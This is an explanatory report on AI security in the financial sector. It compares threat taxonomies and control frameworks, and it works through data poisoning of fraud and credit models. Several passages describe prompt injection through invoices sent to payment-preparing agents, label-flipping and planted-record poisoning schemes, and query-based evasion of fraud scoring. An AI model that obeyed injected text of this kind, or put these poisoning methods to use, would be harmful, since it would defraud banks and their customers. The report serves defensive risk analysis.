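# Threat taxonomies and control frameworks for AI security in the financial sector

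## Where financial firms use AI and who writes their security guidance

AI security in finance means protecting the AI systems that banks, insurers and investment firms run, so that attackers cannot corrupt, deceive or copy them, or turn them against their owners. A threat taxonomy sorts the ways a system can be attacked or fail into defined categories and subcategories. A control framework lists the measures a firm can take in response. Industry associations write most of the taxonomies and frameworks made for finance, drawing heavily on general catalogues that government agencies and security non-profits maintain. FS-ISAC (2024), an association through which financial firms share intelligence about cyber threats, published six papers on AI in February 2024, one of which combines a taxonomy of attacks with matching controls.

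Criminals also use AI, which is a related but separate problem. In *Financial Services and AI* (2024), its overview of the six papers, FS-ISAC put deepfakes and AI-written phishing among the most pressing concerns. Both can harm victims who use no AI, while attacks on a firm's own AI matter only to the extent that the firm uses it.

### How much AI financial firms use

Most large financial firms now use AI. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, surveyed firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 that answered, 86% were using AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The share was 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators cautioned that the respondents and the scope differed between surveys. In the EU, 92% of banks were deploying AI, according to the European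 Banking Authority (EBA) in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025). Insurers are a little behind on generative AI. EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance and pensions authority, found that nearly two-thirds of 347 insurers were using it, most of them still at the proof-of-concept stage.

These percentages depend heavily on which firms are surveyed. A UK government survey from early 2025, cited in HM Treasury's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, found that only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. Across the economy, larger firms adopted AI at more than double the rate of smaller ones, which probably explains much of the gap. Use is uneven even among the firms that answer regulators' surveys. Wraight (2026) reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that almost half of the respondents to the October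 survey had ten or fewer AI systems, while the ten heaviest users accounted for 43% of the systems in it.

### Three kinds of system and their exposed parts

A predictive model outputs a score or a class. A bank might use one to score payments for fraud. Its data scientists collect past payments, labeled as fraud or not from customers' complaints and investigators' findings, and fit a model to them. For each new payment, the model receives facts such as the amount, the hour, the device and how long the customer has known the payee, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The bank chooses a threshold, say 0.9, and holds any payment above it for a person to examine. A fraudster can choose the amount, timing and route of a payment without getting inside the bank's network, and learns something from whether each payment clears or stops.

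This older kind of system is still common. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre, surveyed 352 financial firms as well as AI vendors and regulators. It found that 57% of the firms were at least piloting AI for fraud detection and 54% for modelling credit risk.

A large language model (LLM) is trained on a very large body of text and generates text, code or instructions to other software. A bank might use one to answer staff questions such as "what documents do we need to open an account for a charity?" The model was not trained on the bank's procedures, so the bank uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which gives the model documents fetched for each question. Software first cuts the bank's manuals into passages and indexes them. When an employee asks a question, the software searches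 the index and sends the model a prompt containing the closest passages, the question and the bank's standing instructions. The model writes its answer from those passages, so anyone who can edit a manual can influence the answers.

An agent is a language model that can use tools and take actions over several steps. For example, a bank's accounts department might use one to prepare payments to suppliers. When an invoice arrives by email, the model reads it and outputs a request to look up the supplier. Ordinary software runs the lookup and returns the result as text. The model then requests a check against the purchase order, and the process continues until the model has filled in a draft payment. The bank sends the money after an employee approves the draft.

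Firms typically leave that last step to a person. Of the 105 firms that completed the full UK survey, 80% had deployed agents, as DIGIT reported, but mostly to support decisions that people make. About 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% let agents initiate payments, execute trades or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to in the coming year.

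The table sets out what an attacker can reach in each of the three examples.

| Part | Payment fraud score | Staff question answering | Payment-preparing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Past payments and their labels, some of which fraudsters generated | The model provider's text, plus any examples the bank adds | The same, plus records of earlier tasks if the bank trains on them |
| Model | Its decisions, visible as cleared or held payments | Its answers, visible to every employee with access | Its choice of steps, visible in drafts and replies |
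| Prompts and inputs | No prompt; the fraudster shapes the payment itself | Employees' questions and the bank's standing instructions | Standing instructions, invoices and emails from outside |
| Document store | Usually none, though the model may draw on customer records | Manuals, policies, contracts | Supplier records, purchase orders, past invoices |
| Tools | None, though a score can trigger an automatic hold | Document search | Ledger lookup, payment drafting, email |
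| Supplier | Vendor of the model or of the data it uses | Model provider and cloud host | Model provider, cloud host and makers of the tool connections |

The bottom row of the table deserves more attention than its position suggests, because few firms train a language model from scratch. In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 63% of financial firms built internal workflows on external models, and 76% used models from OpenAI. In the UK, third-party systems made up 39% of all reported AI systems but 53% of those that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. Wraight reported that 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of third-party AI, against 77% for AI they had developed internally, and that 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. For much of the table, then, the bank depends on somebody else's security and has limited means of checking it.

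### The vocabulary of risk

Security frameworks share a small set of terms, and an old fraud that doesn't involve AI can illustrate them all. A criminal emails a bank's accounts department, poses as the bank's office cleaning company, and asks the department to send future payments to a new account.

The threat is this impersonation. The weakness, the flaw that the attack exploits, is that clerks change account details based on an email alone. A control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits the harm. In this case, a clerk telephones the cleaning firm on a number already in the bank's files before changing anything. A control objective states what the control must achieve and leaves the means to the firm. An example is "the bank confirms every change of payment details through an independent channel", which the firm could meet with a telephone call or a message through a secure supplier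 portal.

Inherent risk is the risk before any controls apply, and residual risk is what remains once they are in place. Suppose the bank expects ten such emails a year, each worth £20,000 to the criminal, and would fall for all of them if it had no checks. Its inherent risk is £200,000 a year. If the telephone call stops nine out of ten, the residual risk is £20,000, and managers have to decide whether to accept that or pay for another control. (In practice many firms grade risks as low, medium or high, because they lack the data for a sum like this one.)

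The calculation holds only if clerks actually make the calls. Whether firms carry out their controls is also a current issue for AI. In the full UK survey, 94% of firms had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported testing for data leakage or reviewing systems periodically. A firm that counts the policy as a control will underestimate its residual risk.

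### What is different about AI

All of this vocabulary carries over to AI. Two properties of the technology make it harder to apply.

One difference between AI and conventional software is that an AI system's behaviour comes from data. If a bank writes a fraud rule, such as "hold any payment above £10,000 to a new payee", an auditor can read it, and an attacker has to get at the code to change it. A learned fraud model has no such rule to read. Its behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers set during training, so somebody who alters the training data can change that behaviour without touching any software. Testing offers limited protection because testers can try only a sample of the possible inputs, and an attacker needs just one that they missed. Repairs are also slower, because engineers usually cannot remove a single unwanted behaviour directly and may have to clean the data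 and train the model again.

The other property is that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. In the staff assistant, the bank's standing instructions, the employee's question and the fetched passages all reach the model as one sequence of text. Markers separate the pieces, and developers train models to give the bank's instructions priority over anything in a document. But that priority is learned behaviour, so it holds most of the time but not always. Database engineers faced a similar problem decades ago, when attackers typed commands into web forms, and largely solved it by having programs send commands and user data separately. Language models have no way of separating the two that offers the same guarantee.

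With a payment agent, a criminal who once had to persuade a clerk can instead write in an invoice that the supplier has changed banks and has already confirmed the new account by telephone. Security specialists call this prompt injection, text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. The old control objective still applies, but the agent changes where the bank can safely put the control. If the requirement to confirm new details exists only in the agent's prompt, the model will usually follow it, but a cleverly worded invoice may sometimes override it. If the payment software refuses any account number that a person has not confirmed, nothing in the invoice can get round that check, whatever the model does.

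### Who writes the guidance

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) is a non-profit founded in 1999 with more than 5,000 member firms. It mainly shares intelligence among members, so that an incident at one bank can warn others. Practitioners wrote its AI papers. A Wells Fargo executive chaired the working group, and an American Express engineer was vice-chair. The group offered the papers as "point-in-time" guidance for firms to adapt to their size, needs and risk appetite.

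FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation, is part of the Linux Foundation and hosts software and standards that financial firms develop together in public. It maintains the AI Governance Framework (AIGF), an open catalogue of risks and mitigations. Carter and Ellison (2026) argue in *AI and Open Source in Financial Services* that sharing this work makes commercial sense because banks rely on similar software and answer to the same regulators, so none gains an advantage by writing its own compliance framework. They also hold that traditional risk frameworks are "structurally unequipped" for the speed of autonomous agents. That judgement is informed opinion, drawn from a half-day meeting of about 50 executives and specialists that FINOS convened. It applies most to broadly autonomous agents, which 2% of firms in the full UK survey had. It is more credible as a claim about the near future than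 about the present.

KPMG, a consultancy that contributed to the Cyber Risk Institute's AI framework, describes the institute as a not-for-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations that aims to unify risk management standards. The institute's established product, the CRI Profile, condenses a general cybersecurity framework to suit financial regulation. In February 2026 the institute added the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF), which has 230 control objectives.

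The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council and the US Treasury also contributed to that framework. The Council is the US industry's forum for working with government to protect the sector, and the Treasury, the US finance ministry, leads on the government's side. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* explains that the framework and a shared glossary of AI terms came from the Council's AI group and a committee of US financial regulators. The Treasury presented both as practical resources for institutions of any size. Its backing gives them weight but does not make them legally binding.

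The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the major economies to monitor risks to the global financial system. It makes recommendations, and its members decide whether to implement them under their own laws.

Behind the financial documents stand three general sources:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes an AI Risk Management Framework, a separate taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and the Cybersecurity Framework from which the CRI Profile derives.
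- MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of how attackers behave in real intrusions, and ATLAS, its counterpart for attacks on AI systems.
- OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a volunteer community best known for ranked lists of software weaknesses, among them a Top 10 for applications built on language models.

FS-ISAC said it was building on the NIST documents and the OWASP list, among other work, and the FS AI RMF adapts NIST's AI framework. *Threat-Informed Defense for the Financial Sector* (Kini and Bergeron, 2025) describes how MITRE's team, with Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and FS-ISAC, linked the CRI Profile to the attacker behaviours in ATT&CK. Because the Profile was linked to ATT&CK and not to ATLAS, the link helps a bank more with conventional intrusions than with attacks on its models.

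### Voluntary guidance and binding rules

The guidance described above is voluntary. A bank can adopt the FS AI RMF, part of the AIGF, or neither, without being fined for that choice alone. Binding duties come from legislation and from the supervisors who license and inspect firms. These supervisors are the FCA and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority in the UK; the Federal Reserve and several other agencies in the US; and national authorities and the European Central Bank in the EU, where the EBA and EIOPA coordinate. A voluntary framework can help a firm organise its evidence for an inspection, but following one does not fulfil the firm's legal duties.

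Many of the binding rules that matter for AI security cover technology in general. European insurers told EIOPA that they use the Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law on financial firms' IT, alongside the AI Act to manage their reliance on suppliers. The UK's rules for critical third parties, which are suppliers whose failure could disrupt the financial system, took effect on 1 January 2025. The Treasury has since designated four suppliers, one company each from Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Wraight notes that regulated firms remain responsible for their own supplier checks and contingency plans.

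Not everyone in the industry accepts that division of responsibility for AI. When the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked who should answer for AI in finance, regulators most often chose the regulated institution (38%), but only 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI vendors agreed; both groups preferred to decide case by case. The law on AI agents that handle money is also unsettled. The UK government's adoption plan of July 2026 treats payments by agents as a test case for wider uses. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT publishes Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), the plan's immediate task is to clarify how existing legal and regulatory frameworks apply to such payments or need to adapt.

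## How the financial sector classifies threats to AI

Financial firms can choose among several lists of threats to AI, and the lists differ on what counts as a threat. This matters because security teams tend to use their chosen list as a checklist and may never examine a threat it leaves out.

### The FS-ISAC taxonomy

FS-ISAC's *Adversarial AI Frameworks*, one of the six papers of February 2024, contains an early and detailed list of threats. Two of its five named contributors were from American Express, and the others were from Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs and FS-ISAC. The working group wanted a standard taxonomy of generative AI threats for the financial sector. It also wanted to find gaps in existing frameworks and influence their next versions. The group thought NIST's AI Risk Management Framework had too little on hallucinations, deepfakes and the security of AI assistants, among other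 topics.

The group focused on language models because they have the broadest uses and form a common base for multi-modal models, which handle images, audio or video as well as text. It defined 15 threats. The "Kind" column in this table is not part of FS-ISAC's scheme.

| Threat | Meaning | FS-ISAC's group | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | A model presents false information as fact | New | Failure |
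| Prompt injection | Malicious text makes a model bypass security measures or drop its original instructions | New | Attack on AI |
| Toxicity | A model gives hateful or harmful responses | New | Failure |
| GenAI-generated attacks | Criminals use AI for phishing, deepfakes, malware or fraud; insiders leak secrets to outside models | New | Attack with AI |
| Third-party LLM supply chain compromise | An intruder breaks into a model provider and reaches prompts or data stored there | New | Attack on AI |
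| Multi-modal threats | Injected prompts, for example in images or sound, mislead a model's users | New | Attack on AI |
| Ethics | AI-made content gives no credit to its sources | New | Failure |
| Excessive agency | A model has too many functions or permissions, or too much autonomy | New | Weakness |
| Societal biases | Outputs show bias by gender, race, religion and so on | New | Failure |
| Model theft | Somebody copies a proprietary model without permission | New | Attack on AI |
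| Insecure design | An application lacks security controls | New | Weakness |
| Poisoning | Somebody tampers with training data or a model to change its decisions | New | Attack on AI |
| Data extraction and leakage | Private data escapes from a model, a dataset or an outside component | Existing | Attack on AI |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Outside software, datasets or plug-ins contain flaws | Existing | Weakness |
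| Denial of service | Resource-heavy requests slow a model or raise its running cost | Existing | Attack on AI |

Only seven of the 15 threats are attacks on AI systems. Four are failures that can happen without an attacker, three are weaknesses that an attacker might exploit, and one covers attacks that criminals carry out using AI.

FS-ISAC classifies 12 of the threats as unique or novel to generative AI and the other three as existing cyber threats. This division is unreliable. FS-ISAC lists poisoning as new, but *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, traces it to 2006, when researchers attacked software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. FS-ISAC itself notes that biases are not unique to generative AI. It lists data extraction as an existing threat, but this includes membership inference,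 which means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Ordinary software has no training data, so this attack has no real equivalent there. A security manager who assumed that existing tools covered the three older threats could be wrong about at least one.

### How a category branches

Poisoning has the clearest internal structure of the 15 threats. FS-ISAC divides it by target, type and the attacker's knowledge, so an analyst can describe a poisoning attack by choosing one entry for each.

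Attackers can tamper with pre-training data, the very large body of text from which a language model first learns, and this can affect everything the model produces. They can also tamper with fine-tuning data, a smaller set that adapts the model to a particular use, in which case the damage is mostly limited to that use. Or they can target the trained model itself, for instance when a supplier delivers one that contains malicious code.

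Types of poisoning attack are defined by their effect on the model. An availability attack makes the whole model inaccurate. Targeted poisoning changes the output for a few inputs, and subpopulation poisoning changes it for groups of similar inputs. In both cases, the model otherwise works normally. A backdoor takes effect only when the attacker's trigger is present.

The attacker's knowledge can be complete (white box), partial (grey box) or absent (black box). FS-ISAC gave white-box attacks less attention than the others.

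Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model to sort customers' complaints by urgency, and a contractor who prepares the examples marks every complaint about one merchant as trivial. An analyst would record the target as fine-tuning data, the type of attack as subpopulation poisoning and the attacker's knowledge as grey box. These entries help the bank choose controls. It can use the target to decide whose access to restrict, and the attacker's knowledge to judge how much it would gain by keeping details of the model secret. Overall accuracy is a poor test for this type of attack, because a model that mishandles complaints about one merchant in thousands will still score well.

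FS-ISAC divides other categories in a less orderly way. It divides prompt injection partly by route, such as text a user types or material the model retrieves, and partly by result, such as running malicious code. It divides data leakage by the kind of information leaked (sensitive data, intellectual property or personal data) and lists much the same attacks under each.

The categories also overlap. Unauthorised access to stored prompts appears under third-party compromise, insecure design and data leakage, and denial of service appears under several headings besides its own. Two analysts at one bank could therefore file the same incident under different categories, and this inconsistency becomes a bigger problem if FS-ISAC's members want to compare how often each threat occurs.

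### Errors in the FS-ISAC text

Several definitions in the paper are wrong, probably because of copying and pasting. The most serious mistake is in the longer definition of excessive agency on page 30, which repeats the definition of model theft (copying proprietary models) and then adds a sentence on societal bias. The short definition on page 5 is sound. A bank that copied the longer one into its policy on agents would address model theft but not what its agents may do.

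FS-ISAC swaps two definitions on page 32, describing violations of non-commercial licences as vulnerabilities in open-source components and the use of vulnerable components as a licensing problem. A reader who relied on these definitions might refer a security flaw to lawyers. On page 21, FS-ISAC gives two entries about malicious code the definitions of misinformation and disinformation.

FS-ISAC also lists model inversion as a type of poisoning. In a model inversion attack, an attacker queries a trained model and infers facts about its training data from the answers, which changes neither the data nor the model. FS-ISAC describes the same attack in similar words under data leakage, where it belongs. The error matters because checking incoming training data, a control against poisoning, does not stop inversion.

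Readers can correct these mistakes fairly easily once they notice them, and the short definitions at the front of the paper are more reliable than the long ones. The omission of evasion from the 15 threats probably does more harm. Evasion means changing an input so that a deployed model misjudges it. FS-ISAC gives it about a page near the end, with a diagram of technique names from NIST and a few defences, and says it lacked space for the details. It mentions evasion only because developers sometimes build predictive models into multi-modal ones. A bank whose main AI system scores payments for fraud could work through the whole list without finding the attack that fraudsters are most likely to try.

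### The NIST taxonomy

FS-ISAC drew on an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy. Vassilev and colleagues, who wrote the taxonomy, assume an attacker in both its predictive AI and generative AI halves. They classify each attack by the type of AI system, the stage at which it happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

| Dimension | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Training or deployment | Training (including fine-tuning) or deployment |
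| Goal | Disrupt availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy | The same, plus enabling misuse |
| Capability | Control of training data (with or without its labels), the model, its source code or the inputs it judges; ability to query it | Control of training data, the model or the outside material it reads; ability to query it |
| Knowledge | White, grey or black box | The same |

An availability attack stops other people from using the system reliably. An integrity attack makes it produce outputs that suit the attacker. A privacy attack obtains restricted information, which for Vassilev and colleagues includes information about the model itself. Copying a bank's credit model therefore counts as a privacy attack even if no customer's data leaks. Enabling misuse means getting around the restrictions an owner has placed on a generative model, such as a ban on writing malware.

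A fraudster might make a series of small payments to learn what a bank's fraud model lets through, then shape a large payment to match. This attack violates the integrity of a predictive system at the deployment stage. It is black-box evasion because the fraudster can query the model and control its inputs but knows almost nothing about how it works. Since the attack depends on repeated queries, the bank could defend against it by limiting how many payments a new account can try in a day.

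Considering an attacker's capabilities also helps a firm judge whether an attack is plausible. A backdoor usually requires the attacker to control some of the training data and, later, the input that carries the trigger. A corrupt employee at a data vendor could control both by working with a loan applicant, while a stranger on the internet may control neither.

Vassilev and colleagues state that their taxonomy excludes conventional attacks on the computers that host AI, which they leave to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. It also excludes design flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy. A bank using it would need separate lists for stolen passwords and hallucinations.

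NIST's 2025 edition differs from the one FS-ISAC used. FS-ISAC reported that NIST listed targeted poisoning under predictive AI, but the current index lists it under both predictive and generative AI. The 2025 edition also adds a short section on agents. The index gives each class of attack a code, such as NISTAML.024 for targeted poisoning, which firms can use to match their records. NIST has acknowledged an error on the page where the index begins, so it is worth checking NIST's website before copying codes from Vassilev and colleagues.

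### Three other ways to divide the field

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024) came out a month after FS-ISAC's paper and draws on 42 interviews held in late 2023, mostly with financial firms and their suppliers. Its scheme is much simpler than FS-ISAC's, with separate lists for attacks on AI and attacks made with AI. It lists four threats to AI systems: data poisoning, data leakage while a model is in use, evasion, and model extraction (copying a model by querying it repeatedly). It also lists four ways attackers use AI: social engineering (deceiving people into giving access or money), writing malicious code, finding vulnerabilities, and spreading disinformation. It has separate discussions of impersonation and of suppliers.

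A list of four threats is easy to remember, and all four apply to the predictive models that banks have used for years. Prompt injection is not listed by name. An analyst could perhaps classify it as evasion, which the Treasury defines broadly as giving a model a strategic input to get a desired output, but a bank that uses AI agents to handle payments would need more detail.

The AIGF from FINOS groups its risks as operational, security, or regulatory and compliance. These categories match the departments of a bank more than the steps of an attack. This makes it easier to find an owner for each risk, but it separates a breach from the business losses that follow.

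An academic scheme goes into far more technical detail. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, reviewed research on attacks relevant to financial AI and sorted it into 17 subtypes over three stages of a system's life:

- Training and updating has six subtypes. Three are data poisoning, divided by whether the attacker alters labels, alters other facts in the records, or inserts whole records. Three are model poisoning, mostly in federated learning, where several institutions train a shared model by exchanging updates to it instead of customer data.
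- Deployment and inference has four subtypes of evasion, which differ in how the attacker finds a deceptive input.
- Operation and monitoring has seven. Four are prompt injection, from single disguised characters up to instructions hidden in outside documents. The other three are deepfakes that target "know your customer" checks, by which a bank verifies somebody's identity.

Of these schemes, only this one accounts for the constraints of finance. For example, someone who alters a company's accounts to deceive a model must still make them add up, so they can make fewer kinds of changes than someone altering a photograph. Zeng and colleagues also stress that banks retrain their models repeatedly, so a small distortion can persist and grow.

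Some of the distinctions matter more to researchers than to banks. For example, two of the evasion subtypes differ mainly in whether the attacker calculates a change in one step or refines it over many. The difference is useful when designing a stress test, but a fraud team looking at a suspicious payment could rarely tell which method produced it. The 17 subtypes also omit model extraction and membership inference, which is a large gap. Zeng and colleagues limited their scope to attacks on the integrity and availability of decisions and on trust in them, and largely set privacy aside.

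The scheme also does not show that all 17 attacks work against financial systems. Zeng and colleagues' table links one method of distorting clusters to transaction analysis, but its inventors tested it on images and text. The table links another attack to credit and fraud models, but the evidence for it is an experiment with synthetic two-dimensional data. Both are reasonable candidates for testing, but a bank should not treat them as demonstrated threats to its own models.

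### One poisoned data feed under each scheme

An invented case shows how much the choice of classification scheme affects what an analyst notices. A bank buys repayment records on 200,000 companies from a vendor and uses them every quarter to retrain the model that scores small-business loans. A criminal bribes an employee of the vendor to add records of 2,000 fictitious florists that all repaid their loans on time. The retrained model rates florists as unusually safe borrowers. The criminal then sets up several florists on paper, borrows as much as the bank will lend them, and disappears.

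The bank's accuracy test may well miss this. If the test data come from the same feed, they also contain fictitious florists, and the model predicts those correctly.

| Scheme | Where the case goes | What an analyst would notice | What an analyst could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC | Poisoning (subpopulation, grey box) and supply chain vulnerabilities | Both the tampering and the dependence on outside data | The target, since the options suit language models and not a credit model trained from scratch |
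| NIST | Predictive AI, training stage, integrity, control of training data, grey box; closest to targeted poisoning | What the criminal needed to control and know | The vendor, since the entry would be the same for a corrupt employee of the bank |
| Treasury | Data poisoning, with a separate discussion of third-party data | The need to ask how the vendor gathers and prepares its records | Which loans the attack affects, and why accuracy looks normal |
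| AIGF | Security risk | Which department should respond | The credit losses, if the entry never reaches the lending staff |
| Zeng and colleagues | Training and updating, instance-level data poisoning | That someone added whole records, and that retraining could preserve the effect | The contract with the vendor and the bank's means of checking it |

No single row of the table would be enough for the bank. Under FS-ISAC's supply chain category, somebody would question the vendor, while under the academic category a data scientist would look for sudden growth in one type of company. The bank probably needs both. If it can maintain only one scheme, FS-ISAC's is the better starting point for this case because it covers the purchase as well as the tampering. The bank would still have to revise the poisoning entry to cover predictive models.

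### Threats without an attacker

Suppose instead that nobody bribed anyone, but a software fault at the vendor duplicated the records of 2,000 real florists with good repayment histories. The bank makes similarly bad loans, and the same check on the incoming data would have caught the problem. The NIST taxonomy does not cover this case because there is no attacker, but FS-ISAC includes it under biases in training data.

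A fair argument for FS-ISAC's decision to include hallucination, bias and ethics is that staff who discover a problem often do not know its cause. If a bank's assistant quotes the wrong overdraft fee, the model may have hallucinated or somebody may have altered the document it read. A team that deals only with attacks might reject the report before anyone has found out which happened.

Attackers can also exploit failures they did not cause, such as hallucinations. Coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. A criminal who notices a recurring invented name can publish malicious software under it and wait for programmers to install it. FS-ISAC lists hallucinated packages among its examples and suggests scanning any program's third-party components when building it.

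The main argument against a combined list is that accidental failures and attacks behave differently. If an assistant misstates a fee in one answer out of 1,000, a bank that receives 10,000 questions a day can expect about ten errors a day, estimate their cost and decide whether to accept it. But an attacker who finds a wording that reliably produces the error can use it as often as they like, so the average rate is a poor guide to the loss. Rating hallucination and prompt injection on one scale of likelihood hides this difference.

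Responsibility also differs by type of risk. The U.S. Department of the Treasury mostly left bias, unethical uses and false outputs out of its report, but suggested that firms might handle them through model risk management, banking's established practice of validating and monitoring models. US lenders must also monitor their models' results to comply with fair lending laws, whether or not an attacker is involved. Security teams lack the legal knowledge and authority to decide whether a credit model treats applicants fairly.

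On balance, there is a good case for including hallucination as a threat, a weaker one for bias and a poor one for ethics. FS-ISAC has two definitions of ethics, one about missing credit for the sources of AI-made content and the other about safe and responsible use in general. A security team couldn't work out what to look for from either. A bank could keep all 15 entries and record whether each one needs an attacker. It could then measure the accidental failures by sampling and test the others by trying to cause them.

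### Attacks made with AI

FS-ISAC's category of attacks generated with AI is hard to place among threats to AI, because many of these attacks would work just as well against a victim that uses no AI. In 2024, according to press reports cited by the Treasury, fraudsters in Hong Kong used AI to pose as a company's chief financial officer on a video call and persuaded an employee to transfer $25 million. Firms can guard against this kind of fraud as they do against forged emails, by telephoning the supposed requester to confirm the request.

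A deepfake can also be an attack on AI. Many banks let customers open accounts by showing their face to a camera, and software compares the face with an identity document. If a criminal deceives that software with a synthetic face, the bank's own model makes the mistake. This is evasion in NIST's terms, which is presumably why Zeng and colleagues include deepfakes in a taxonomy of attacks on financial AI. The bank needs to test and improve the model and have people check doubtful cases.

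The sector has a good practical reason to include attacks made with AI in its list, since leaving out deepfakes would have omitted much of what firms were losing money to. Most of the financial firms' representatives whom the Treasury interviewed said that successful real-world attacks involving AI had so far mainly been social engineering and identity spoofing. That evidence dates from late 2023 and covers only attacks that firms had noticed, so successful poisoning might be missing from it.

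In August 2026, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors about frontier AI, the most capable models available. FStech's *Andrew Bailey warns frontier AI could accelerate cyber threats* reports that he ranked it among the most significant emerging risks to financial stability because it could make cyberattacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* adds that the board urged financial firms and their technology suppliers to get better at fixing vulnerabilities and recovering from attacks. The board also told them to prepare for disruption at several firms at once.

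Other official bodies had raised similar concerns that summer. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) acknowledged that data on real-world use were limited, but found consistent evidence that these models can discover large numbers of software vulnerabilities, many of them severe. A July bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, noted that banks and payment systems depend on long chains of software and suppliers. A large improvement in attackers' abilities could therefore do damage well beyond one institution.

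These warnings are mostly about attacks on ordinary software, a subject the FS-ISAC taxonomy of 2024 covers poorly. Its category of attacks made with AI has entries for deepfakes, phishing, bots and malicious code, but none for finding vulnerabilities. The closest entry is reconnaissance, a broad term for researching a victim and its technology. The Treasury's shorter scheme, published in March 2024, has held up better on this point. It lists vulnerability discovery, and the Treasury warned that attackers might find and exploit flaws faster than firms could repair them.

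Adding an entry to the FS-ISAC list would help only a little. In a June 2026 note, the International Monetary Fund drew attention to the speed of attacks and to the infrastructure and service providers that many firms share, and argued that new types of cyberattack were not the main worry for financial stability. A taxonomy sorts attacks by type, so an old attack stays in the same category even if it becomes 100 times faster. To see the change, a bank has to compare how quickly attackers exploit new flaws with how quickly it repairs them.

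## Poisoned data and compromised suppliers

Poisoning is slow compared with the software attacks that regulators warned about in 2026. If a criminal gets false records into a bank's payment data in March, they have no effect until the bank retrains its fraud model on them, perhaps in June. The delay makes the attack hard to trace but also gives the bank time to inspect the records before they do harm.

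### How false labels reach a fraud model

Suppose a bank trains its model on one million past payments, 2,000 of them labelled "fraud". If an attacker switches 100 of those labels to "genuine", this changes 0.01% of the data but 5% of the fraud cases. Errors among the frauds matter far more than errors among the genuine payments because the model has so few frauds to learn from.

The damage depends on which 100 labels the attacker switches. If they are scattered across many kinds of fraud, the model probably gets slightly worse at detecting all of them. But suppose the attacker relabels as genuine 100 of the 120 examples of one scheme, in which a fraudster registers a new phone on the victim's account and empties the account late at night. Training pushes the model's score for similar payments towards the share that are labelled as fraud. If few genuine payments look like this, that share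 is now about 20 in 120, or 0.17. A bank that holds payments scoring above 0.9 will let these payments through once the model is retrained.

A criminal can poison the training data without breaking into a database. Many of the labels come from customers' disputes, so a bank might treat any payment that nobody disputes within 90 days as genuine. A criminal could steal small sums and refund the victims who complain, so that they withdraw their disputes. It is easier still to add new records by recruiting people to open accounts and sending payments between them that imitate the planned fraud. Nobody disputes these payments, so the bank's software labels them all as genuine, and the money never leaves the criminal's control. False disputes about an honest shop's sales could also train the model to block that shop's customers.

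Regular retraining lets an attacker poison a model gradually. In the synthetic-data experiment that Zeng and colleagues cite, the model's error rate was only 0.73% after ten rounds of retraining but reached 30% by the fifteenth. A bank that compares each new model only with the previous one could miss a similarly slow initial rise in errors.

Overall accuracy gives little warning here, as with the complaints about one merchant. A model that missed all 2,000 frauds would still be 99.8% accurate. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) reports the same problem in an experiment with vehicle sounds. The researchers relabelled 48 recordings of trucks as cars, which was 0.5% of the training set. The model then mistook about 96% of trucks for cars, yet its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the examples, so even misclassifying every truck could lower accuracy by at most about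 three percentage points. A bank can detect such failures fairly easily by measuring the share of frauds its model catches for each scheme.

### Broad damage, single targets and hidden triggers

The phone scheme is an example of subpopulation poisoning, while an availability attack damages the whole model. In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) flipped 5% of the labels in a set of one million insurance claims and reported that the share of frauds their model caught fell from 88% to 47%.

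That result deserves caution because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Given the reported false-positive rate of 2.8%, the poisoned model could have had its reported accuracy of 74.5% only if almost half the claims were fraudulent. About 93% of its fraud alarms would then have been correct, but the paper reports 38%. The abstract also states that several defences restored much of the lost accuracy, but the paper reports no results for them.

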